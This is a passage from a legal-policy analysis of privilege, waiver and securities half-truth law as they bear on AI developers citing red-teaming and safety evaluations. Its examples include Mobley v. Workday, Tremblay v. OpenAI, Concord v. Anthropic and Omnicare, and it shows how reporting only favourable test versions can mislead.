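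OpenAI has argued for a broad waiver over tests of its models. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing for copyright infringement cited ChatGPT outputs in their complaint. OpenAI demanded their other test results, including those that did not help them. A magistrate judge ordered the authors to produce all their tests and account settings, as Duane Morris (2024) reported. In August 2024, the district judge reversed the order, according to eDiscovery Today (2024). The authors' lawyers had written the prompts, so the unfavourable tests would have revealed the lawyers' thinking about the case. Akin Gump adds that the authors still had to produce the prompts and outputs behind the results they had cited.

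A developer that quoted this decision to withhold its failed tests would be relying on a weak comparison. A few successes are enough to show that a model can produce a certain output, however many attempts failed. But a developer that says its safeguards work makes a claim about the attempts as a whole, and the failed tests are the best evidence against that claim. Most developers also run their safety tests to make release decisions, not to prepare for a lawsuit.

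### Keeping privilege by disclaiming reliance

A party can usually keep its privilege by promising not to use the protected material. In *City of Petaluma v. Superior Court* (2016), a former employee sued a city that had commissioned a lawyer's investigation after she left. The city raised the same kind of defence as Intuitive but did not rely on the investigation to support it. The California Court of Appeal let the city keep the report confidential.

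This also protects the opponent, because the party cannot rely on the report in court while keeping it secret. But the party has to decide in time whether to rely on it. In *Doe v. Schuylkill County Courthouse*, as Duane Morris describes it, the judge made the defendants decide, after two years of litigation, whether they would invoke their lawyers' advice.

A party can lose privilege even if it disclaims any defence based on its lawyers' advice. McGuireWoods cites *State Farm v. Lee*, a 2000 Arizona case in which an insurer said it had investigated the law and reached a well-founded belief that its conduct was legal. The insurer expressly disclaimed an advice-based defence, but the court still ordered it to produce the relevant documents because its position depended on what it had learned from its lawyers.

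### A developer that pleads its red-teaming

Suppose a hospital sues a developer after criminals use its model to break into patient records. The developer pleads that it took due care because its staff and an outside firm had attacked the model's safeguards for months and found no serious jailbreak. Its lawyers had commissioned the outside firm's report to help them advise on the company's liability. They had also commissioned a report from a second firm, which found a serious jailbreak, but the developer does not mention that report. Under an approach like *Paknad*, a court would rule roughly as follows.

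| Material | Protected before the plea? | Must the developer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine test plans, prompts, transcripts and success rates | Usually not | Yes, if relevant, whether or not it cites the tests |
| The favourable report that lawyers commissioned | Probably | Yes, including findings and notes that bear on how good the testing was |
| The unfavourable report that lawyers commissioned | Probably | Disputed |
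| Legal advice on the wording of the system card | Yes | No, unless the developer relies on the advice |
| The lawyers' analysis of the break-in | Yes, as work product | Usually not, unless the developer relies on it |

The hospital could therefore obtain most of the evidence without proving a waiver. The developer could object that a request is too burdensome, or ask the judge to restrict who sees working jailbreaks. (A few laws, such as the US rules on fair lending, separately protect some companies' tests of their own conduct.)

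The difficult question is whether the developer can withhold the unfavourable report. The hospital would argue that the developer has put all its testing at issue, and that nobody can judge that testing without the worst result. The developer would reply that it is relying only on its staff's tests and the first firm's report. *Erie* gives it some support, because that decision requires reliance on the privileged material itself. Under *Paknad*, much would depend on how the developer words its defence. If it pleads that its testing was thorough, it would have difficulty excluding a test of the same safeguard. If it pleads only that one firm found no serious jailbreak, it has a better argument for withholding the other report but a weaker defence. Even then, the hospital could ask what the developer knew about the jailbreak, because privilege does not protect facts.

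The developer's legal advice would probably stay secret. Due care depends on what a reasonable company would have done, so a court does not need to know whether the developer believed it was acting lawfully. That could change if the hospital sought punitive damages and the developer argued that it had believed in good faith that the release was legal.

A developer might respond by having lawyers commission more of its tests and claiming privilege over the results, but courts do not have to accept such claims. In September 2026, a federal judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 documents in the lawsuits over social media addiction, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The claimants' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

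### The chatbot injury suits

OpenAI has already used its testing as a defence. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, is suing the company and blames ChatGPT for his death. In its answer, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also objected that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats that "require more context". The family could make the same objection to a summary of OpenAI's tests. To dispute that the testing was thorough, they would want to know which conversations the testers tried, what counted as passing and how often the model failed.

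In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought *Raine* and other suits together. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that there were twelve suits in total and that the judge had paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. According to the National Law Review, the claimants allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Both sides have therefore made the quality of the tests part of the dispute. Coverage of these cases mentions no ruling on access to the tests, although many discovery decisions go unreported.

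Related cases suggest that OpenAI would struggle to withhold everything. In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give newspapers and authors 88 million output logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected books and articles. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that the judge also found that a witness OpenAI had chosen to speak for it was not properly prepared, which had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

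On 3 December 2026, a judge rejected OpenAI's request to seal the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reports that the judge allowed narrow redactions, including of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons. The dispute was about public access to chat logs, not safety tests, but a judge could similarly redact dangerous instructions from a red-teaming report and leave the result visible.

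### What a model release lacks

The waiver rule seems fair in court partly because an opponent will lose something if a misleading claim succeeds. The opponent also has a reason to look for mistakes and can use what it finds. When a developer publishes a system card, the people at risk may not know that they are, and few of them could analyse a test transcript. An outside reviewer could do this for them, but the developer may be free to refuse access.

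In a lawsuit, a judge can also decide how much the developer must disclose and punish it for refusing. At a release, the developer normally decides how much to disclose. In *Erie*, the court found no waiver even in jail officials' sworn pre-trial testimony, partly because they were not speaking to a "decisionmaker or fact finder". On that reasoning, a blog post that praises safety tests would be even less likely to waive privilege.

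A judge rules on the evidence, so a party that withholds its evidence weakens its case. Intuitive could have kept its reports secret by giving up the part of its defence that relied on them. A developer that stops citing a test may lose some public trust, but it can usually still release the model. Unless a regulator or an important customer insists on seeing the evidence, the developer loses much less by withholding it than it would in court.

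Parties to a lawsuit already have a general duty to disclose relevant evidence. Privilege is an exception to that duty, and waiver removes the exception. Outside court there is usually no such duty for waiver to restore, so the waiver rule cannot show that a developer has a legal obligation to open its evaluations at release.

The rule lends some support to the moral argument. Courts value the confidentiality of legal advice very highly, yet they sometimes override it when a party asks a judge to trust something its opponent cannot check. Most safety evaluations have a weaker claim to secrecy. If a developer asks a government to allow a release because its tests went well, the government is deciding on that evidence, and it is hard to see why a competent reviewer should not examine it. The argument is less straightforward when a developer praises its tests only to the public.

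## Citing tests in public without opening them

Workday, which sells hiring software, tells the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests its products for bias. Rejected job applicants sued Workday for discrimination and asked to see the tests. In May 2026, a federal court in California ruled that Workday could withhold the tests and that the fact sheet did not change this.

### Mobley v. Workday

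Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He blames its screening software, which he says discriminates by race, age and disability. His suit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is now a nationwide collective action. The applicants asked for the data, code and results of the company's bias tests on features that score how well a candidate fits a job.

Workday argued that the tests were both irrelevant and privileged. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who was handling pre-trial disputes, rejected the first argument. Favro reports in *AI Governance* that she thought the tests had "probative value", even if they were not the best evidence of discrimination. But she accepted the claim of privilege, so the applicants could not see the tests.

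Four facts helped Workday. Its lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, and the purpose was to get legal advice. Only people who needed the material for that advice had access to it, and Workday had given none of it to a regulator. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler wrote that this was more than "mere direction" by lawyers.

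The applicants had objected that privilege covers communications, not facts, and that engineers had written the code. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a law firm's newsletter for defence lawyers, Judge Beeler answered them by relying on *Suboh v. Bellsouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia. That decision held that raw data is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

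This reasoning is more convincing for the choice of data than for the results. A finding that the software rejected older applicants twice as often would reveal little about a lawyer's thinking, but it would be hard to interpret without knowing which applicants the lawyers included.

If raw data is not privileged, the applicants could in principle run their own test, but they would need data on job applicants that came from Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to demand this data from its customers, some of whom had already told the applicants to ask Workday instead. The applicants won access to Workday's federal filings on its own workforce, because the company uses the same tools in its own hiring. These filings may show disparities, but they can't replace a test across thousands of employers.

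The applicants also argued that Workday had waived its privilege, partly by promoting its tests in the fact sheet. Beeler held that "invoking the mere existence" of the tests outside litigation did not waive the privilege. Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. If it had, it would have risked losing the privilege, much as the employer in *Paknad* did by relying on its investigation.

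The applicants asked the district judge, Rita Lin, to overturn the order. On 24 June 2026 she let it stand, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", as Houston Harbaugh reports. District judges defer to magistrate judges on such questions, so her decision supports the order less strongly than a fresh ruling would have. Neither decision binds other courts, and the dispute could return if Workday uses the tests in its defence.

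The judge in *Mobley* also did not decide what happens when a company publishes its results. He or she treated the fact sheet as disclosing only that tests existed, while a system card gives scores and draws conclusions from them. An older case involved a much fuller disclosure.

### Von Bulow and the public

In 1982, a Rhode Island jury convicted Claus von Bulow of assault with intent to murder, for injecting his wife with insulin. His new lawyer, Alan Dershowitz, won an appeal, and a second jury acquitted von Bulow. Two of his wife's children then sued him on her behalf over the same events. In 1986 Dershowitz published *Reversal of Fortune*, a book about the case that described some of his confidential conversations with von Bulow. Von Bulow encouraged the book and promoted it on television, although the plaintiffs had warned that they would treat publication as a waiver of attorney-client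 privilege.

The trial judge ordered von Bulow to disclose the rest of the conversations in the book and everything else he had told any of his defence lawyers on the same subjects. The judge reasoned that both the public and the courts now try major cases. He thought it unfair for von Bulow to tell the public part of the story and then claim secrecy for the rest when he was sued.

In the Second Circuit's *In Re Claus Von Bulow* (1987), the appeal court agreed that von Bulow had given up privilege over what the book revealed, but it protected everything else. If a witness tells a court half of a conversation, the opponent needs the other half to correct a possibly misleading account, but a book puts no evidence before the court. The judges accepted that public disclosures could be "one-sided" or "misleading", but found "no legal prejudice" as long as von Bulow did not use them in the case.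 The trial judge could reconsider if the secrecy later misled or disadvantaged his opponents at trial.

Most courts now follow this rule, according to McGuireWoods. Mondaq's *Tempting Fate* describes a court that applied the rule to a Wal-Mart memo because the company had not tried to use the memo in the lawsuit. Other courts have disagreed. Montgomery McCracken (2011) quotes a ruling against the Lago Agrio plaintiffs, Ecuadorians who were suing Chevron over oil pollution. The court objected to their releasing favourable material in a "calculated public relations campaign" while using privilege to withhold related documents. A developer that publicised only its best privileged results could face the same objection, but it could usually answer well by citing *von Bulow*.

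### When readers have decisions to make

*Von Bulow* protects the opponent in a lawsuit. But readers of a system card, unlike most readers of *Reversal of Fortune*, often have a decision to make about its subject. A hospital may buy access to the model, an investor may put money into the company, and an official may decide the government need not intervene. If the card omits the worst results, any of them may choose badly. The only reason this harm is not "legal prejudice" is that they are not in a lawsuit.

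Even so, *von Bulow* can still be right, because waiver would do little for these readers. It would give the documents to one litigant, perhaps years later and on condition of keeping them confidential. The laws against misleading investors and customers address the public statement more directly. A broad waiver could also penalise a company for publishing some of its results, but not a competitor that publishes none.

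The rule is more awkward when a reader does sue. Suppose the hospital bought access because the developer claimed in its system card that the model's safeguards stopped nearly all attacks, and the hospital now alleges that this was misleading. Under *von Bulow*, the hospital cannot put the developer's privileged tests at issue by quoting the card. Only the developer can do that, for example by citing the tests to show that the claim was true. If it merely denies the allegation and leaves the hospital to prove its case, it can keep those tests secret, even though the lawsuit is about a public claim based on them. It would still have to produce relevant tests that were never privileged, so what the hospital can see depends largely on which tests are privileged.

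### Running tests through lawyers

Lawyers have advised developers on how to make red-teaming privileged. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend two separate programmes, one for business purposes and one for legal advice. They base this on the example of the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach. A court held that the investigation directed by outside lawyers was privileged.

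Under this advice, outside lawyers hire the red-teamers for the legal programme and avoid the firm that does the company's ordinary testing. The contract states that the purpose is legal advice, the reports link findings to legal risks, and few employees see them. Eichen and colleagues say the safest course is to disclose nothing from this testing to regulators or the public, or to keep any disclosure as minimal and general as possible. They worry that even publishing a summary could waive privilege over the underlying findings. Under *Von Bulow*, a public summary is less likely to do so than one the company uses in court.

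Companies have legitimate reasons to involve lawyers, who are better placed than engineers to judge whether an output infringes copyright or breaks discrimination law. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025), which promotes the law firm's own service, argues that technical teams often cannot foresee legal problems. Confidentiality may also make a company more willing to test. Red-teaming leaves a long paper trail, as Eichen and colleagues point out, and an opponent could use it to show that the company knew about a flaw. But advice to tell regulators as little as possible is hard to reconcile with asking them to trust the results.

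A claim of privilege can also fail. In October 2025, a federal court in New York rejected one of OpenAI's privilege claims in a group of copyright suits. The claim covered a spreadsheet in which employees had described and evaluated ChatGPT's answers to various prompts. OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had directed the work to help with copyright compliance, but according to Mondaq, no one sought or gave legal advice in the document. The court treated it as a business document.

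Favro reports in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that OpenAI also tried to withhold messages on "model safety and training". In some, employees considered ignoring legal advice but did not say what the advice was. The court ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed material but protected passages that recorded actual legal advice. It also individually examined messages in a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up for legal questions and found that several did not qualify for protection.

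In the same litigation, the district judge later overturned a separate finding that OpenAI had waived its privilege, according to eDiscovery Today's *Order is “Clearly Erroneous”* (2026). So a court may be reluctant to remove privilege from legal advice and still refuse to treat an engineer's test record as legal advice.

The dangerous-capability tests in a system card look much more like OpenAI's spreadsheet than Workday's bias tests. Developers run them to decide whether to release a model, often because their own policies require it. Engineers and outside specialists usually design them, many employees use the results, and the company may share them with a government. A developer could ask its lawyers to supervise some extra tests, but it would struggle to make the whole programme privileged without making it much less useful for developing the model. Laws that require testing would further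 weaken the claim to privilege, because a company that tests to comply with them is not testing mainly to get legal advice.

Privilege does not protect facts, so an opponent can also question employees about any jailbreak that the lawyers' red-teamers found. This is a useful check on the two-programme strategy, but the opponent needs to know what to ask and whom to question.

A developer could still commission red-teaming for legal advice, say publicly that independent experts had attacked the model, and keep the findings private. *Mobley* suggests that the privilege would survive as long as the statement was true and the developer did not rely on the findings in court. The public would know that experts had tested the model, but not whether the results were reassuring.

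### Tremblay and the unfavourable results

Courts have considered whether a party that cites some tests must disclose the rest, but mostly in copyright suits where the developer sought the disclosure. The two judges in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed about whether the plaintiffs had to disclose the rest of their ChatGPT tests, mainly because they classified the prompts differently.

Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce everything. He regarded the failed attempts and account settings as closer to "bare facts" than to legal opinions, and held that the authors had put all of their results at issue by citing some of them. The authors suggested that OpenAI could run its own tests. eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) reports Illman's reply that OpenAI could not reproduce the authors' results without their exact prompts and settings.

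District Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin reversed the order and classed the lawyers' prompts as opinion work product, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). A waiver of factual work product can extend to everything on the same subject, but a court orders disclosure of a lawyer's opinions only if they are at issue and the other side has a compelling need for them. OpenAI had shown neither. The authors suing OpenAI had to produce only the exchanges they had cited and the account settings in use at the time, according to Mondaq's *Rules for Use of AI-Generated Evidence in Flux*.

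This distinction is another reason the final ruling would give a developer little help. Engineers and contractors write most red-teaming prompts, so even if a developer could call the failed tests work product, they would probably count as factual work product. Citing the successful tests could then open the rest to outside scrutiny.

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), music publishers are suing over song lyrics in Claude's answers. The publishers had produced the 4,659 exchanges they relied on. Anthropic asked for the rest, arguing that the successes would prove little if they had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the request too broad because the publishers were citing the exchanges only as examples of infringement. She left Anthropic free to make narrower requests.

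By December 2025, the publishers planned to have witnesses testify that the safeguards Anthropic had added did not stop them from getting lyrics out of Claude with prompts that "anyone could do". Van Keulen ruled that Anthropic could not properly cross-examine those witnesses without seeing their failed attempts, and ordered the publishers to produce all the prompts and outputs that investigators and client witnesses had submitted since the suit began. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quotes the order, which covered prompts that lawyers had drafted for the investigators. The lawyers' other prompts stayed protected.

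Van Keulen required the publishers to provide only statistics on the tests they had run before suing, such as the ratio of successful to unsuccessful prompts. She also required only statistics on what they had found in a random sample of Claude's records. If the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the denominator". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that she ordered separate counts of infringing outputs, disputed outputs, answers the safeguards had blocked and other harmless outputs.

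The sample shows another way to deal with selective testing, since neither side could improve its case by choosing which exchanges to count. It contained five million exchanges, and the parties expected about 6 in every 100,000 to be relevant, or roughly 300 in total. That is enough to estimate the true rate with a margin of error of about 11% of its value.

The availability of a sample also influenced a June 2026 ruling in *Disney v. Midjourney*. Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, wanted the prompts that Disney and its co-plaintiffs had tried but left out of their complaint. The court refused, holding that the unused prompts would reveal the lawyers' thinking. It added that their number was "infinitesimal" beside the tens of millions of subscriber prompts at issue, which the parties planned to sample. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), a post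 on the law professor's blog 43(B)log, objects that the ruling makes it harder to find out how easily a user could get an infringing image.

A developer that says its safeguards work is making the kind of claim that led van Keulen to order disclosure of the failures. Outsiders usually have no random sample to check the claim against, especially before release. At a minimum, they need to know how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded. OpenAI's card for Astra leaves out the number of successful jailbreaks, though publishing it would give attackers little help.

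### What waiver law can support

None of these cases requires a developer to open an evaluation just because the developer has praised it in public. In *Mobley*, the court protected Workday's tests even after a public statement that they existed. In *von Bulow*, the court protected the undisclosed parts of conversations that a lawyer had partly revealed in a bestselling book. The rulings in *Tremblay* and *Concord* apply only to parties that have used their tests in a lawsuit.

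The law more strongly supports a duty to open tests when the developer cites them to a regulator. Beeler counted it in Workday's favour that no regulator had seen the material. The judges in *von Bulow* also distinguished an earlier case in which a company had waived privilege by voluntarily giving documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Like a judge, a regulator may act on what a company shows it, and a selective account could lead it to the wrong decision. But the prospect of waiver gives companies a reason not to show regulators privileged tests, which is a serious drawback if the aim is better oversight.

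The duty would need a new legal basis to cover claims made only to the public. Its drafters could borrow van Keulen's principle that the extent of disclosure should depend on what the party is trying to prove. A developer that published one jailbreak to illustrate a weakness would not have to release all its other attempts, whereas one that claimed its safeguards were reliable would have to account for the failures. The drafters would also need to deal with statements like Workday's, because a duty that covered only specific results would give companies a reason to say only that they test.

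## Half-truths in securities and advertising law

US securities and advertising laws govern what a company tells the public about its tests, even when no court would order it to hand over the results. Both generally let a company stay silent, but if it speaks, it may not tell a *half-truth*, a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out.

### Silence and half-truths

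The main securities rule is Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers statements connected with buying or selling a security. A company may not misstate a material fact, or omit one that readers need to avoid being misled by what it has said. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) shows how much legal protection a company gets by staying silent. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. The UN's shipping agency had decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking,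 and its shares fell about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that a separate SEC rule had required Macquarie to disclose known trends that could affect its revenue.

The Court ruled unanimously that breaking the separate rule was not enough, and that Moab had to identify a statement by Macquarie that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. He tells a half-truth if he tells his parents he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it.

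If a developer never mentions its biology tests, investors cannot sue over them under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the results are alarming. Investors have a much stronger case if the developer announces that the model did not help novices in one trial but omits a later trial in which it did. The Supreme Court did not decide how much a company must leave out before a true statement becomes misleading, so lower courts have to judge that case by case.

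The rule may cover system cards, even though developers write them mainly for customers and researchers. In *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), the Second Circuit held that a drug company's advertisements in medical journals could count as statements to investors, because analysts use such technical details to value a new drug. The rule also protects people who buy shares in a private company. But investors must prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly, so an honest mistake in a system card is not enough. They must also prove that being misled caused their loss.

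The law is stricter about a *registration statement*, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains a false statement or a half-truth, or omits a fact that the law required. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

### "We believe this model is safe to release"

A developer's conclusion that a model is safe is usually an opinion. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued over the statement.

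The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it is wrong. A company that says "We believe" concedes that it might be mistaken, so the funds could not win simply by proving that Omnicare had broken the law. But a company does violate Section 11 if it states an opinion it does not hold, or supports its opinion with a false fact. An opinion can also mislead if the company omits material facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite.

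Suppose a developer tells investors, "We believe this model is safe to release." Investors would assume that the developer had tested this model, or one very like it, and that the results broadly supported the conclusion. The statement could mislead them if the developer had skipped the relevant tests, had tested only a much weaker version, or had heard from a government institute that its safeguards were failing.

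More specific claims imply more careful checking. The Court thought an executive who believes the company has "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" seems to have checked more carefully than one who believes it has enough to meet demand. Likewise, a developer that says its safeguards stop 99% of attacks implies it has counted a substantial number of attacks.

The Court did not require companies to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer questions it, the company can say that it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if he later proves right. By the same reasoning, a developer could usually omit the misgivings of one of its seven evaluators. Omitting a severe jailbreak that the evaluator had found would be harder to justify, because the jailbreak is a fact about the safeguards and not just a difference of judgement.

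*Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016) shows how much a company can leave out. Sanofi told investors it was optimistic that US regulators would approve Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, but did not tell them that the regulators had repeatedly criticised its trials because patients knew which treatment they were getting. Investors sued after the regulators initially refused approval. The Second Circuit ruled for Sanofi, partly because sophisticated investors would expect regulators to raise concerns during a review, and because Sanofi had said nothing that conflicted with the criticism. A developer could make a similar argument about criticism from an outside tester, as long as it had not implied that the tester was satisfied.

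Hedging also protects a company, because investors have to read an opinion in context. Anthropic judged the weapons knowledge of its 5.1 models "with some uncertainty", and so promised less than it would have without that qualification. In *Omnicare*, the company warned that liability would stop companies from offering opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that sellers have strong reasons to promote what they sell, and can avoid liability by disclosing the basis of an opinion or admitting how tentative it is.

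The Court drew on an older principle that when speakers know far more than their listeners, they imply that they have good grounds for what they say. In an English case of 1884, the seller of a hotel described its occupant as a "most desirable tenant" although he had been paying his rent late and only under pressure, which the buyer could not easily have known. Readers of a developer's verdict on its own model are in much the same position, because they usually cannot see the tests.

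### Citing only the test that went well

Suppose a developer runs five versions of a safety test on a dangerous model, perhaps with different prompts or tools. Each version has a 20% chance of making the model look safe. If the versions are independent, the chance that all five detect the danger is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So there is a 67% chance that at least one version makes the model look safe, in which case the developer can truthfully report that the model passed that version.

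How much that report should reassure a reader depends on what the reader knows about the other versions. Suppose the reader initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each version.

| What the reader knows | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| The developer ran one version and the model passed | 82% |
| The developer ran five versions and the model passed at least one | 60% |
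| The model passed one version and failed the other four | 0.1% |

For the single test, the calculation is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2). If the reader knows only that the model passed at least one of five versions, the evidence is much weaker, because a dangerous model would also do this 67% of the time. The full record is strong evidence that the model is dangerous, because a safe model would hardly ever fail four versions out of five. But in all three situations the developer could truthfully write, "The model passed our test."

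In practice the versions would share some questions, software and blind spots, so their results would not be independent. If the results always matched, a dangerous model would pass all five versions 20% of the time and fail all five otherwise, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them.

A developer can cite results selectively without being dishonest. Its engineers may search harder for bugs in a test when they dislike the result. They may also be right to replace a test, as OpenAI was when it suspected that Astra had already seen some of ExploitBench's flaws. Readers therefore need to know how many versions of a test the developer ran and why it set any of them aside.

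Courts have treated this sort of selection as fraud in at least one medical case. In 2002 the drug company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune had cut deaths by 70% among patients with mild to moderate cases of a fatal lung disease. InterMune disclosed that the trial had missed its main goal, but not that it had chosen this group of patients after seeing the results. A jury convicted InterMune's former chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2013. President Trump later pardoned him.

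### Results before and after safeguards

A developer can also mislead by reporting only half of a comparison. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to test each model both without safeguards and with them. Testing without safeguards estimates how much harm someone could do after stealing or jailbreaking the model, while testing with them estimates how often the released model will help with a dangerous request.

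| | Safeguards refuse reliably | Safeguards refuse unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe to offer online, but the developer must guard against theft and jailbreaks | Not safe to release in any form |

If a developer reports only that its model reliably refuses harmful requests, readers can't tell how serious a jailbreak would be. They also can't tell whether the safeguards contain a dangerous ability if the developer reports only the ability.

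Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four then-leading models. They used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate what each model knew. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests for help and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
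| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the refusal results would think that o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro posed a similar risk, although o1 knew much more, and one who saw only the accuracy scores would think the same of o1 and GPT-4o, although GPT-4o complied with far more of the dangerous requests. The numbers are rough because Bowen and colleagues tested only thirty-nine requests and had no access to versions without safeguards. They relied on the released models' willingness to answer multiple-choice questions, which gives only a minimum estimate of what each model could do.

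Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only for the model with safeguards. It stated that refusals had become more frequent but did not give the rate. Google also let customers train the model further on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove, according to Bowen and colleagues. Refusal rates are little help in judging the risk from a customer who has trained the model not to refuse.

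A developer could object that if its model cannot help make a weapon even without safeguards, that argument is enough, and it need not measure how often the model refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate shows whether the safeguards will be ready for more capable models. That is a good reason to run the test, but omitting the refusal rate does not make the claim about the current model a half-truth, since the claim is just as well supported without it. It is more serious to report the refusal rate and omit what the model could do without safeguards. "The model refuses 99% of dangerous requests" suggests that the danger is under control, and a reader might think differently on learning what harm the remaining 1% could do.

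### Borrowing an expert's authority

Securities law adds requirements when a company uses an expert's work to persuade investors. Under SEC Rule 436, a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report in its registration statement, and attributes it to the expert, must file the expert's written consent. An expert who consents becomes liable under Section 11 for that part of the document, unless they can prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe it was true.

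If a developer's registration statement quoted an outside firm's finding that its safeguards held, the firm might have to defend that finding in court. The firm would then have a strong reason to insist on enough access and to object to a flattering summary. But a company doesn't have to name an expert just because it relied on one. The SEC's staff says a company doesn't need the expert's consent if management presents the conclusion as its own and says it considered an expert's work. A developer could use the same wording to avoid making its tester liable.

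Experts may also refuse to let companies quote them. Until 2010, an exception let companies quote credit ratings without the rating agencies' consent. When Congress repealed it, the agencies refused to consent. SEC rules required ratings in the prospectuses of many bonds backed by loans, so public sales of those bonds stalled until the SEC's staff agreed not to enforce the requirement. A small nonprofit that tests models without payment would have even more reason to refuse.

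The rules for mining companies come closer to requiring that an evaluation be opened to outsiders. Under subpart 1300 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, a company that reports its mineral reserves must base the figures on the work of a "qualified person", a mining professional with at least five years' relevant experience who belongs to a recognised professional body. For an important mine, the company must publish that person's signed report when it first announces reserves and again if they change materially. The report must explain how the company collected and analysed its samples, how the qualified person checked the data, and which assumptions matter. The qualified person may be an employee, but the company must disclose this.

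A rule for AI similar to the one for mining reports would require a developer that cited its tests to publish an account of them signed by a named evaluator. The account could state how many versions the developer had run without revealing the questions, just as a mining report leaves out most of the raw data.

Even a careful report can rest on corrupted evidence. In the 1990s the Canadian company Bre-X claimed an enormous gold discovery in Indonesia, but someone had added gold to the crushed rock samples behind the claim. Mining companies normally keep half of each drill core so that others can retest it, but Bre-X had crushed nearly all of its cores whole. The fraud collapsed in 1997 after a prospective partner drilled its own holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold. Canada later introduced its own rules on qualified persons. Letting an outsider run new tests on a model would provide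 a similar check on a developer's safety evaluation.

Delaware company law requires a *fair summary* of an expert's analysis in some circumstances. In *In re Pure Resources* (2002), the oil company Unocal owned about 65% of Pure Resources and offered to exchange its own shares for the rest. A committee of Pure's directors advised the other shareholders against the offer. The committee had advice from two investment banks but told shareholders almost nothing about the banks' analysis. Vice Chancellor Strine blocked the offer until shareholders received a fair summary of that analysis. He reasoned that shareholders learn more from a bank's calculations than from its conclusion.

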